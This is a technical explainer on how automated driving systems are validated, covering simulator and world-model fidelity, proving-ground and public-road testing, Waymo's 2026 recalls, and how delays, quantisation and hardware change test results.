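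Engineers can add a mirror to a simulation once somebody thinks of it, but rare human behaviour is harder to list in advance. Wang Liang, chief R&D architect of Baidu's self-driving division, gives examples in Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), including an arguing couple who suddenly lay down in a vehicle's blind spot. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing specialists at nine companies in six countries. The specialists add new scenarios from road data and AI generators, but none described an established method for deciding when a collection of scenarios covers enough.

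### Looking real and working like the real thing

An image that looks realistic to a person may not be realistic for a detector, which may depend on details that people overlook. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tested how closely these two kinds of realism agree. They used ten image generators to make synthetic versions of 96 frames from KITTI, a widely used set of recorded drives. They then gave the real and synthetic images to three perception models, one of which marks the area where the car can drive.

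The generator whose images came closest to their intended appearance scored 0.59 for image similarity, but the drivable area found in its images had an overlap of only 0.38 with the area found in the real ones. Another generator had the highest overlap of the ten, 0.58, although it scored 0.25 for similarity and the group classed it as a failure because its images were so distorted.

Matching outputs can also mislead, because a steering model might give the same angle for both images while relying on lane markings in one and on the sky in the other. Safaei and colleagues estimated which pixels each output depended on by searching for a small change to the image that would shift the output by a set amount. In 60 further pairs, agreement between outputs had almost no correlation with how much the resulting maps of important pixels differed (−0.07, −0.05 and −0.02 for the three models).

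The maps are uncertain. For two of the three models, changing how the maps were made changed the ranking of the generators. The experiment therefore can't show which generator is best, but it does give a reason not to substitute one kind of similarity for another.

### What the common measures miss

Image-similarity scores compare pixels, or small patches of them, across the whole picture. A distant pedestrian 40 pixels tall and 15 wide covers 600 of the 2 million pixels in a typical image, or 0.03%, so the score would barely change if the simulator left the pedestrian out.

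Detection accuracy is closer to what matters, but it is an average, so it can hide differences in which objects are detected. A detector might find 90 of 100 pedestrians in real images and 90 of the same 100 in simulated ones, yet miss a different ten in each. Manivasagam and colleagues avoid this problem by matching detections object by object, but they still found that standard detection scores were weak indicators of whether the planned path would be the same in simulation as in reality. Missing a car in a distant car park lowers the detection score as much as missing a truck in the automated vehicle's own lane, but only missing the truck changes the planned path.

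Trajectory error is the distance between the simulated and real paths, either averaged over time or taken at the end. An error of 30 centimetres is harmless on an empty road but can determine whether the car touches a pedestrian. Some studies instead report a correlation between two signals, which can hide a consistent error, because a simulated car that always turns the wheel half as far as the real one still has a correlation of 1. Daza and colleagues also used a version that shifts one signal in time to find the best match, which removes any delay from the comparison.

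No single measure tracks an error from the sensor to the test outcome. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measures into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 of the 235 studies used more than one family, and three used all four. Finding out whether an error changes the test result also requires running the same test in both environments.

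### Scenes rebuilt from recordings

Artists traditionally built virtual streets by hand. *LiDARsim* (2020) attributed part of the gap between simulation and reality to the lack of variety in these scenes. Newer methods build the scene from a recorded drive instead.

A neural radiance field is a learned function that gives the colour and density of every point in space. Gaussian splatting replaces the function with a large number of soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids, each with its own position, shape, opacity and colour. In both methods, a computer adjusts the scene until images rendered from the recorded camera positions match the recorded images. Each pixel blends everything along its line of sight, from front to back:

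pixel colour = Σ *cᵢ* × *αᵢ* × (1 − *α*₁) × … × (1 − *αᵢ*₋₁)

Here *cᵢ* is the colour of the *i*-th ellipsoid and *αᵢ* its opacity. If the nearest one is 60% opaque, it supplies 60% of the pixel's colour. If the next is 50% opaque, it supplies half of the remaining 40%, or 20%, and everything behind them supplies the last 20%.

*UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adapted neural reconstruction for closed-loop tests. The system separates the fixed background from the moving road users, so engineers can add, remove or move cars. It then renders new camera images and lidar data as the test car drives its own route.

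The results are most reliable near the recorded route. From a single viewpoint, a small ellipsoid 20 metres ahead can look identical to a larger one 25 metres ahead, so the computer can place a pedestrian at 20 metres instead of 25 and still match the recorded image. But if the test car moves 2 metres to the left of the recorded route, the pedestrian appears half a metre out of place against the background. For surfaces the recording never captured, such as the front of a car filmed only from behind, UniSim uses a neural network to make a plausible guess.

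Lighting can also be wrong, because a reconstruction can keep the shadows and reflections of the original drive after the objects that caused them have moved. The specialists interviewed by Song and colleagues said that Gaussian splatting still struggles with materials, reflections and objects that change shape, as a pedestrian does when walking.

### Generative world models

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change in response to the car's actions. It learns from large amounts of video and driving data, so it can generate places and events that no fleet vehicle has recorded.

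Waymo (2026) built its Waymo World Model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers control it with driving commands, a layout of the road and traffic, or written instructions. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. The company says reconstructions made with Gaussian splatting break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, while its model stays realistic. It published no figures to support this, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* (2026) notes that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluation.

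The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with lidar. Waymo describes this as its most realistic and factual option because it starts from real footage. But a dashcam doesn't record lidar, so the model generates every lidar point.

Baidu's Apollo World generates the next moment of a scene from the current one and the car's steering, accelerator and brake commands. According to 机器之心, it repeats this frame by frame, with simulated drivers and pedestrians who adjust to what the car does. Engineers can make the traffic denser or more aggressive.

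Frame-by-frame generation lets small errors build up. If each frame made a pedestrian 0.1% taller, a 1.7-metre person would be 3.1 metres tall after a minute at ten frames per second. Waymo says that maintaining stable quality gets harder and takes more computation as a simulation gets longer, and it developed a more efficient version of its model for long scenes.

Baidu proposes five criteria for a driving world model. The basic requirements are that actions have consequences and that other road users react. Physical accuracy, consistency over time and real-time speed are desirable additions. That ranking suits a system that also trains the driving software, but physical accuracy should be a basic requirement for a safety test, because a scene in which everyone reacts sensibly can still give the wrong stopping distance.

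### Checking invented content

Engineers can't compare a generated tornado with a recording of the same tornado, but they can check whether the model gets known things right:

- **Withheld drives.** Engineers give the model the first seconds of a real drive that it never trained on, along with the driver's actual commands, and compare the rest with the recording.
- **Physical limits.** A car braking at 8 m/s² from 40 km/h should stop in 7.7 metres. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², it should need 12.3 metres. Engineers can measure how far the generated car travels.
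- **Permanence.** A parked van should have the same size and position after the test car has driven around the block.
- **Agreement between sensors.** The lidar points on a pedestrian should line up with the pedestrian in the camera image.

Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend using data held out from training to evaluate new viewpoints, road users' reactions, consistency over time and agreement between sensors. Each check has limits. The same model generates the camera image and the lidar data, so they can agree perfectly on a pedestrian who walks through a wall. Good results on ordinary drives are also only weak evidence that a world model is accurate for the rare events that make it attractive, because there are few recordings of those events for comparison.

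### Fidelity depends on the purpose

The specialists interviewed by Song and colleagues judged a simulator by what they wanted to learn from it. A simulator that is good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception. A planner can receive a pedestrian's position directly from the simulator, in which case it doesn't matter whether the pedestrian looks like a person or a grey box.

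| Question | What must be realistic | What can be simple |
|---|---|---|
| Does the car plan a safe path around a pedestrian? | The pedestrian's movement and the car's motion | Camera images and lidar data |
| Does the software detect a pedestrian in a dark coat? | Light, materials and sensors | The car's motion |
| Can the car swerve while braking hard? | Tyres, road grip and delays | The appearance of the street |
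| Can the car merge into dense traffic? | The reactions of other drivers | Tyre behaviour at the limit of grip |

Each simplification also limits the conclusions a test can support. If the planner always receives the pedestrian's exact position, the test can't show what happens when perception detects the pedestrian half a second late.

The table also applies only if engineers can separate planning from perception. A simulator can't supply the pedestrian's position directly to a driving system that is a single learned model, so even a test of its planning needs realistic camera images and lidar data.

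## What do proving grounds and public roads show, and what limits them?

Proving-ground tests use the car's real tyres, brakes and sensors instead of models of them. Engineers have to stage everything else with physical props, and setting up a scenario that a simulator loads in seconds can take them half a day.

### A track test, step by step

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a test at GoMentum, a proving ground in California, in which a self-driving car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and then walked on.

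The team first equipped the car, a Lincoln MKZ running Baidu's open-source Apollo software. It had a lidar, three cameras, a precise satellite-positioning receiver and an electronic link that let a computer steer, accelerate and brake. Ordinary satellite positioning can be off by several metres, but a base station at a known location measured the error and sent the car a correction, which reduced its error to about 2 centimetres.

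The car then has to approach in the same way every time. Knauss, Schröder and colleagues (2017) explain in *Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles* that tests of driver-assistance functions use a robot to drive the car because they need more precision than a human driver can provide. An ADS drives itself, so it needs no robot, but it also chooses its own speed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* that the tester can't control that speed, which makes it harder to time the other road users.

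At GoMentum, a motor pulled a jointed pedestrian dummy across the road on a low platform. The manufacturer designed the dummy to look like a person to the car's sensors. Other proving grounds use a robot platform that drives itself and carries either a pedestrian dummy or a soft imitation car.

The dummy must start walking at the right moment. The GoMentum team wanted it to start when the car came within a set distance, but the platform didn't support this, and an operator judging the distance by eye wasn't accurate enough. Instead, the team started a countdown when the car began to move, and an operator triggered the dummy when the time ran out.

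Small timing errors can change where the car hits the dummy. If the operator is 0.3 seconds late, a dummy moving at 5 km/h is 42 centimetres behind schedule, or 23% of the width of a 1.8-metre-wide car. In Euro NCAP's basic crossing, that is almost the difference between an impact a quarter of the way across the car's front and one in the middle.

Newer equipment can correct for this by radio. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a system from the test-equipment company Humanetics in which the car and the robot platform both have precise positioning. A base station sends the car's movements to the platform, which adjusts its own movements so that both are in the intended positions when the test begins. The same project can also add virtual traffic to a track test.

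After each run, the team saves the sensor data, software logs and recorded positions, then resets the car and the dummy. The GoMentum team counted a run as a failure if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the dummy. The front bumper was 2.1 metres from the centre and each side was 0.95 metres from it, so the rule required 40 centimetres of clearance in front of the car but about 1.5 metres beside it. Some runs therefore failed without coming close to a collision.

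### Repeated runs can disagree

The GoMentum team chose seven concrete scenarios and completed 23 runs. The table gives the shortest distance between the centre of the car and the dummy in each run.

| Pedestrian starts after | Walks before pausing | Pauses for | Closest distance in each run (m) | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 s | 4.5 m | 2.7 s | 2.1, 2.2, 4.0, 6.2 | 2 of 4 |
| 11.5 s | 4.2 m | 2.9 s | 2.4, 3.2, 1.6, 2.2 | 3 of 4 |
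| 8.5 s | 4.2 m | 2.1 s | 7.2, 7.9 | 0 of 2 |
| 8.8 s | 5.0 m | 2.0 s | 3.4, 8.0, 14.4, 8.1, 8.5 | 0 of 5 |
| 10.0 s | 4.9 m | 1.0 s | 1.9, 6.4, 5.7 | 1 of 3 |
| 7.6 s | 6.9 m | 2.9 s | 2.8, 8.5, 7.9 | 0 of 3 |
| 8.4 s | 6.3 m | 2.5 s | 6.4, 9.0 | 0 of 2 |

In the first scenario, the car hit the dummy in one run and stayed more than 6 metres away in another. Possible causes include the hand-operated trigger, small errors in the car's starting position, and driving software that doesn't behave identically each time.

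One run is therefore weak evidence. A car that fails a scenario half the time will pass a single run half the time, and will pass four runs in a row one time in 16. Liu and colleagues run each case three times and count it as a failure if any run ends in a collision. If a car crashes in a quarter of its runs, that rule would detect the failure only 58% of the time.

### Hours per run

Setting up the scenario and calibrating the equipment at GoMentum took about eight people four hours. About 25 runs, at 10 to 15 minutes each, took another half day. If all eight people stayed for the whole day, each run took about 2.6 person-hours. Even if those runs were a random sample of real crossings and the car passed them all, they would show only that its failure rate was below about 11%.

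A larger programme becomes impractical on a track. Liu and colleagues designed a test of 14 driving skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in or turning left across traffic. Testing 11 of those skills requires 585 cases, each run three times, for a total of 1,755 runs. At GoMentum's pace, those runs would take 37 to 55 eight-hour days, not counting set-up. The group ran the full programme in simulation with the open-source driving software Autoware. On the track at Mcity, it tested only two skills with a Tesla Model 3, which passed both. The group said that limited resources kept the track test small and that its aim was to show the method works on a real track.

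In 2015 and 2016, Knauss and colleagues interviewed 26 specialists, who said that carmakers tried to minimize proving-ground testing because of its cost.

The small number of runs is also a problem if the manufacturer knows in advance what they will be. In *Use of scenarios to demonstrate the safety of automated road transport systems* (2023), the French transport ministry's infrastructure and transport directorate (DGITM) recommends choosing test parameters at random so that developers can't tune a system to a known set of cases, though it acknowledges that this can be more work. On a track, a new speed may take only a few minutes to arrange, but a new junction can require another morning of calibration.

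### What is real on a track

On a track, the stopping distance depends on the actual tyres, brake pressure, suspension and road surface, including details that a modeller might overlook. When the GoMentum team repeated some of its track tests in simulation, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator had not accurately modelled a slight uphill slope.

The sensors are real too, so the lidar has its true beam pattern, the camera takes its usual time to adjust to changes in light, and radar waves reflect off nearby objects.

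A track test also includes the car's actual delays, so nobody has to estimate them. If a busy computer takes longer than usual to process an image, the car reacts later. A hardware bench can reproduce delays in the control unit, but a track test also includes those in the sensors, wiring and brakes.

These advantages depend on which car is tested. The Lincoln at GoMentum ran Apollo on an industrial PC with a consumer graphics card, so its delays are not evidence about a production car with a different computer. Even with a production car, a measured stopping distance applies only to the surface, tyres and temperature of the test.

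### Why a track can't stage a busy street

The specialists whom Knauss and colleagues interviewed said that proving grounds could not yet handle complex scenarios with several moving objects. Equipment has improved since then, but *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (2022) still listed scenarios with several dummies as a recommendation for the future.

Every road user added to a test needs its own platform, positioning and radio link, and all the road users have to be in the right place at the right time. If each one independently arrives within the permitted margin in 90% of runs, the team has to discard 10% of runs with one road user, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

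The ADS makes the timing harder because it reacts. Suppose a dummy steps out 50 metres before a junction where a second dummy is due to cross. At a steady 40 km/h, the car reaches the junction in 4.5 seconds. If it slows to 20 km/h, it takes 9 seconds, and a second dummy on a fixed countdown has already left the road. A platform that tracks the car's position can wait, but it and everything else in the scene must then wait in a way that looks natural.

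The layout of the track is another constraint, since a team can only use the junctions and lanes that exist there. Chen, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Proving Grounds for Self-Driving?*, developed a method to assess how well a proving ground could accommodate typical situations taken from recorded everyday driving. They applied it to Mcity, Uber's Almono site and Kcity in South Korea.

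### Limits on speed and impact

A failed track test can end in a collision, so the target, the platform and anyone in the car have to withstand it. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car at 60 km/h has nine times as much as it does at 20 km/h. In a head-on test, the target also moves towards the car, so if both travel at 50 km/h, they approach each other at 100 km/h. This helps explain why Euro NCAP leaves head-on scenarios out of its laboratories' regular track runs.

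Track equipment can also rule out scenarios that aren't especially violent. In simulation, the GoMentum team had found a second group of failures, in which the pedestrian started walking much later. These were hard to stage with the track equipment, so the team chose its failure cases from the first group.

High-speed tests need long roads. Mcity has an urban arterial road 1,000 feet (305 metres) long. If a car on a straight of that length accelerates at 2 m/s², holds its speed for ten seconds during the test and then brakes at 6 m/s², it can reach only about 68 km/h, so a freeway test needs a much larger site.

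### Weather

Engineers can wet a track with sprinklers, but they can't schedule fog, snow or a low sun for a particular morning. If the sun is low enough to dazzle the cameras for an hour, they can complete four to six runs at GoMentum's pace, and the light changes between the first and the last.

The measurements at CARISSMA showed that artificial rain can also differ from real rain. Sprinklers wet only part of the site, so a car may enter the rain with dry tyres and a clean windscreen.

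### Dummies and empty surroundings

Track tests use real sensors, but often with imitation pedestrians, cyclists and cars. A dummy may have the right shape and reflect radar roughly as a person would, yet move unlike one. *Testing predictive automated driving systems* recommends dummies that turn their torsos or lean forward before they start to walk, cyclists that turn their heads towards oncoming traffic, and imitation cars with working turn signals.

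These movements matter if the ADS uses them to predict what people will do. Suppose the software recognises that a pedestrian who leans forward is about to step off the kerb, and brakes half a second before the first step. If a dummy slides forward without leaning, the car brakes later and may hit it. The test would then wrongly suggest that the car would not stop for a person on a real street.

The empty surroundings can cause the opposite error, where the track test misses a failure. A lone dummy on bare asphalt is easier to detect than a person among parked cars, signs and other pedestrians, so a car that stops for the dummy might still miss the person.

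It can be hard to tell whether an imitation affected the result. The GoMentum team thought a perception failure had probably caused its one collision, in which the car hit a dummy. Perception is the part of the ADS that depends most on what the dummy looks like, so the test couldn't show whether the car would also have hit a real person.

Replacing the dummy with a volunteer would solve this problem but put the volunteer in danger. *Testing predictive automated driving systems* concludes that the only safe way to study real interactions is to put real people in a simulated environment.

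### Public roads

Public roads have real pedestrians, real weather, all the clutter that a track lacks, and situations that nobody thought to put in a test plan, but engineers give up most of their control. If a certain kind of merge occurs once in 10,000 miles, a team needs to drive about a million miles to see it 100 times, and no two of those merges will be the same. The team can't repeat one of them with new software to find out whether a fix worked.

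For this reason, road driving has often served as a source of scenarios for other environments. The specialists Knauss and colleagues interviewed said carmakers mainly used it to collect data for simulation and did not treat it as a test method in its own right. DGITM's framework uses it for both purposes, with open-road tests before a service starts and monitoring afterwards. New situations from the road go into a shared library of scenarios.

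Measurement is also harder on public roads. On a track, the dummy carries positioning equipment, so engineers know where it was even if the car didn't detect it. Pedestrians on a street carry no such equipment, so if the car's sensors miss them, the car's list of nearby objects will omit them, and engineers may discover the error only if they review the raw recordings or something goes wrong.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

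Everyone nearby takes part in a public-road test, whether or not they agreed to it. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the ADS detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, and it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

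The car had enough time to stop. At about 43 mph, or 19 metres per second, it travelled more than 100 metres in those 5.6 seconds. Braking at 7 m/s², it could have stopped in about 26 metres.

Uber disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving. The last protection was therefore the safety operator, an employee who sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone. The investigators blamed the crash on her inattention and criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

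The crash shows most clearly why as many failures as possible should be found before a car reaches the road. It also shows a weakness in relying on a human operator as a safeguard. An operator may watch a car drive correctly for hours, which makes it hard to stay alert for the few seconds when they need to intervene.

### Safety operators and staged release

When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it put two people in each car. Developers still use safety operators, but even an attentive operator needs time to react, and at 65 mph a car travels about 44 metres in 1.5 seconds.

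An operator who takes over also ends the test before its result is known. If the operator brakes for a pedestrian, engineers can't observe whether the ADS would have braked a moment later. They can recreate the situation in simulation and let the ADS continue, but the answer then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

Staged release limits the danger by expanding driving conditions gradually. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Waymo begins with closed-course trials and then tests in phases on public roads. Waymo's cars drove on California highways for years before the company offered public freeway rides there in November 2025.

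Once the operator leaves the car, the remaining safeguards include remote assistance, limits on where and when the car may drive, and the power of the company or a regulator to withdraw it from service. Waymo and its regulators used several of these in 2026.

### Waymo's recalls in 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed in May with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio, Texas, and that nobody was injured.

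This one event led to a recall of 3,791 vehicles, because they all had the same defect. The cars didn't have to visit a workshop, since Waymo owns them and could make the change itself. While engineers worked on a permanent fix, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood, which in effect made the ODD smaller.

The second recall, in June, covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions on which cars entered freeway construction zones, possibly because the ADS failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. New software addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

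The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 more incidents involving closed lanes, none of which led to a collision or an injury, and another recall of 4,488 vehicles.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, and Waymo restricts freeway driving |
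| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software on all its driverless cars |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents involving closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

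### Evidence about earlier testing

The recalls show that serious faults got through Waymo's testing and into driverless service. The filings don't list Waymo's earlier tests, so the reason is unclear. Waymo's engineers may never have tested a flooded road at 40 mph, or they may have tested one where the water was easier to recognise. They may have seen the car slow down and judged that good enough. A later software update could also have introduced the fault.

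The filings help identify which tests could have exposed the faults. In San Antonio, the car detected the water, so it would have passed a test that checked only detection but failed a closed-loop test that required it to stop before the water. In the Bay Area, one suspected cause was a conflict between avoiding a construction zone and avoiding another hazard. A row of cones on an otherwise empty track would not create that conflict.

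The autumn incidents are stronger evidence of a gap in testing than the spring ones, because by then Waymo knew which situation to test. It had judged the new software good enough to return to freeways, and cars entered closed lanes again. But the later incidents may have had different causes, so they don't prove that the June fix didn't work as intended.

This evidence doesn't give a failure rate, because the filings omit how many construction zones the cars handled correctly. The 13 spring incidents also occurred on only three days. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same place, so their failures don't meet the rule of three's requirement of independence.

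Waymo has to show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency scenes before California lets its driverless freeway service resume. Until then, it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to Paoletto. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 error-free encounters across a variety of construction zones to show that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000.

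## What is lost when a model stands in for the production system?

Simulated tests often simplify the car as well as the road. The driving software may be an early model, the brakes may respond instantly, and the computer may need no time to reach a decision. These differences, called the abstraction gap, can change a test result even if the simulated street is perfectly accurate.

### How a short delay causes a crash

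Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out 14 metres ahead. In the model, the car immediately brakes at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is:

*v*²/2*a* = 13.9² ÷ (2 × 8) = 12.1 metres

The model therefore stops with 1.9 metres to spare. A real car first has to process the camera image, send a brake command and build up brake pressure. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, add the distance covered during this delay, *L*:

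stopping distance = *v*²/2*a* + *vL*

A delay of 0.2 seconds adds 2.8 metres, which leaves 11.2 metres for braking. The car needs 12.1, so it is still moving when it reaches the pedestrian:

impact speed = √(*v*² − 2*a* × 11.2) = 3.7 m/s, or about 13 km/h

| Delay the model leaves out | Result on the road |
|---|---|
| None | Stops 1.9 m short |
| 0.1 s | Stops 0.6 m short |
| 0.2 s | Hits the pedestrian at 13 km/h |
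| 0.3 s | Hits the pedestrian at 21 km/h |
| 0.5 s | Hits the pedestrian at 32 km/h |

The result changes from pass to fail at a delay of 0.14 seconds, so if the production car's delay is longer than that, the model has passed a test the car would fail. Conversely, if engineers cautiously assume a delay of 0.2 seconds and the production car has a delay of only 0.1, the simulation reports a collision that the real car would avoid.

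### What each set-up restores

Each step from the model to the production vehicle replaces an assumption with the real thing. The table shows typical cases.

| Set-up | What it adds | What is usually still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | The driving logic | Production code, computing time and all hardware |
| Software-in-the-loop | Compiled code, sometimes with the final number formats | The car's processor and its timing |
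| Hardware-in-the-loop | The production computer, running in real time | Sensors, brakes, steering and most other control units |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The car's network, brakes and steering | Any sensor whose data the simulator replaces |
| Production vehicle | All sensors, their internal software and the release settings | Nothing, if it matches the car on sale |

### Compiled code

A model can react the moment a pedestrian appears, but compiled code runs at fixed intervals. If the software checks for pedestrians every 50 milliseconds, it can miss a new one for almost that long, and a car travelling at about 50 km/h covers 0.7 metres in that time.

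The code may also store numbers less precisely. If the software records positions as distances north of the equator, a car in northern Italy is at about 5 million metres. A 64-bit floating-point number can hold that distance to about a billionth of a metre, but a 32-bit one can change only in steps of half a metre, which is enough to shift a pedestrian's recorded position from beside the car's path into it.

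Software-in-the-loop tests can reveal both problems, but only if they use the production intervals and number formats.

### Quantised neural networks

Developers usually train neural networks with 32-bit or 16-bit numbers. To run them faster in the car, engineers often convert the numbers to 8 bits, which is called quantisation. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so the conversion rounds each number to the nearest of 256 levels:

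step between levels = (largest value − smallest value) ÷ 255

If the numbers in one layer of the network range from −10 to 10, 8 bits give 256 levels spaced about 0.08 apart. With 4 bits there are only 16 levels, spaced about 1.3 apart.

Each rounding error is small, but the errors can add up over the millions of calculations a network performs. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) measured the effect on two research driving systems, UniAD and VAD, over 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. The driving score combines the share of each route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations.

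| System | Part converted to 8 bits | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Whole network | 38.9 | 29.6 |
| UniAD | Image processing only | 38.9 | 36.6 |
| VAD | Whole network | 34.5 | 28.8 |
| VAD | Image processing only | 34.5 | 35.0 |

The fully converted networks ran 24 to 41% faster but drove worse. Most of the loss came from the later parts of the network, such as object detection and prediction. Converting only those parts gave scores of 29.5 for UniAD and 29.8 for VAD.

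Quantisation can make a network drive much worse or barely change its performance, and engineers can't tell which by testing the original network. *Saliency-Aware Quantized Imitation Learning for Efficient Robotic Control* (2025) converted an end-to-end driving network to 4 bits, and its success rate in a familiar simulated town fell from 82% to 34%. A training method designed for the 4-bit format brought it back to 80%.

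### Computing time

In CARLA's standard benchmark, the simulated world stops while the driving software computes, so a system that needs half a second for each decision drives as if it decided instantly.

*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* also reports what happened when the simulated world kept moving while the driving system computed. VAD's score fell by 25% from its published result, while a lighter system called TCP scored about the same as before. UniAD was occasionally slow to decide because it runs an extra check when it predicts a possible collision, and each check takes more than 150 milliseconds. The car was therefore slowest to react when a fast reaction mattered most. Removing the module that triggers the check raised UniAD's score by 17%. A simulator that pauses during computation would show the benefits of the check but not the delay. These times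 were measured on powerful server graphics cards, so they don't show how long a production car would take.

*DriveWLA* (2026) ran a similar comparison on 436 scenarios. The driving score was 38.4 when the simulator paused for each decision and 26.3 when it kept running. Route completion fell, although the scores for avoiding collisions rose. The average delay of 1.6 seconds included the time taken to draw the simulated scene, which a real car doesn't have to do, so the experiment probably overstates the effect.

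Other researchers add a chosen delay and observe how the driving changes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, did this with 660 simulated drives at each setting:

| Added delay | Driving score | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 56% |
| 0.1 s | 75.6 | 52% |
| 0.5 s | 50.2 | 17% |
| 1 s | 11.3 | 1% |

Weng and Yun found a much sharper limit with a different system. At most 25% of runs included a collision with delays of up to 0.1 seconds, but 83 to 100% did at 0.2 seconds. They had only 12 runs for each configuration, but the change is too large to be chance. In both experiments, the car also made decisions less often as the delay grew, so the results don't isolate the effect of delay. They still suggest that the acceptable delay varies between systems.

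### Processor load

A function can run more slowly in the car than on its own because it shares a computer with other functions. *From Code to Road* (2026) describes a vehicle-in-the-loop bench on which the emergency brake took longer to trigger when a car-following function was also running, a delay that a test of emergency braking alone would have missed.

Average times can hide the problem. Suppose 99 decisions out of 100 take 0.05 seconds and one takes 0.4 seconds. The average is 0.054 seconds, which uses only 0.7 metres of the 1.9-metre margin in the pedestrian example, but the slow decision uses 5.6 metres. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) notes that a race car's stability often depends on the longest delay rather than the average.

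### Network messages

Control units in a car exchange messages over shared networks. A hardware bench often has only one real unit. If the others were absent, the real unit might report a fault and disable driving, so a program imitates their messages. Engineers call this a rest-bus simulation, and Steimle and colleagues include it among the parts of a test bench that can differ from the production car. If the program delivers every message on time, the test can't show what happens when the real network is overloaded.

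Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, measured the effect of lost data. They ran driving software on a small NVIDIA computer of the kind used in robots and vehicles, connected it to the CARLA simulator and deliberately dropped some of the camera images.

| Images dropped | Successful turns | Successful car-following | Successful overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 99.6% | 97% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 88% |
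| 5% | 96% | 98% | 74% |
| 10% | 89% | 94% | 55% |

A test limited to car-following would have suggested that dropped images hardly matter. The experiment measures how sensitive this software is to dropped images, but not how often a production car drops them.

### Sensor firmware and actuators

Many sensors contain their own software, called firmware. To avoid false detections, a radar's firmware might report an object only after measuring it three times in a row. At 20 measurements a second, the third comes 0.1 seconds after the first, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time. A simulated radar without this rule reports a pedestrian too early.

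Brakes also need time to reach full force. If braking builds up steadily over a time *T*, the extra stopping distance is approximately:

*vT*/2

With a build-up time of 0.3 seconds, the car in the pedestrian example needs about 2.1 more metres to stop. That is slightly more than its margin, so it hits the pedestrian at about 5 km/h.

Steering also adds delay. *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers with Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation* (2026) reports that a computer on a test bench calculated each steering command in less than 0.03 milliseconds, but the wheel followed about 130 milliseconds later, so timing only the computer would have missed almost all of the delay. The paper also cites a delay of about 200 milliseconds in an automated vehicle with a production steering system.

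### What practitioners report

Song and colleagues give the most direct account of these problems in industry. They interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, each at a different company. Five worked for vehicle manufacturers. The interviewees were based in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium, and had 2 to 12 years of experience in automated driving.

The interviews lasted 45 to 75 minutes and covered testing practices, challenges and possible solutions. The researchers labelled relevant passages in the transcripts and grouped them into themes, without choosing the themes in advance. Participants could correct their transcripts.

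A senior engineer at a UK technology company said that networks built with development tools such as PyTorch may behave differently after engineers convert, optimise and install them on a vehicle's more limited computer. Participants described ways to make a network fit, including quantisation, pruning (removing parts of it) and distillation (training a smaller network to imitate it). All of these change the network, so teams then test it again in simulation.

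A researcher at a Swedish vehicle manufacturer said software simulation may be enough for some functions but can't expose hardware failures or delays. A system tester in China described serious, occasional failures that are hard to reproduce even under identical conditions. Nobody offered a general solution to that problem.

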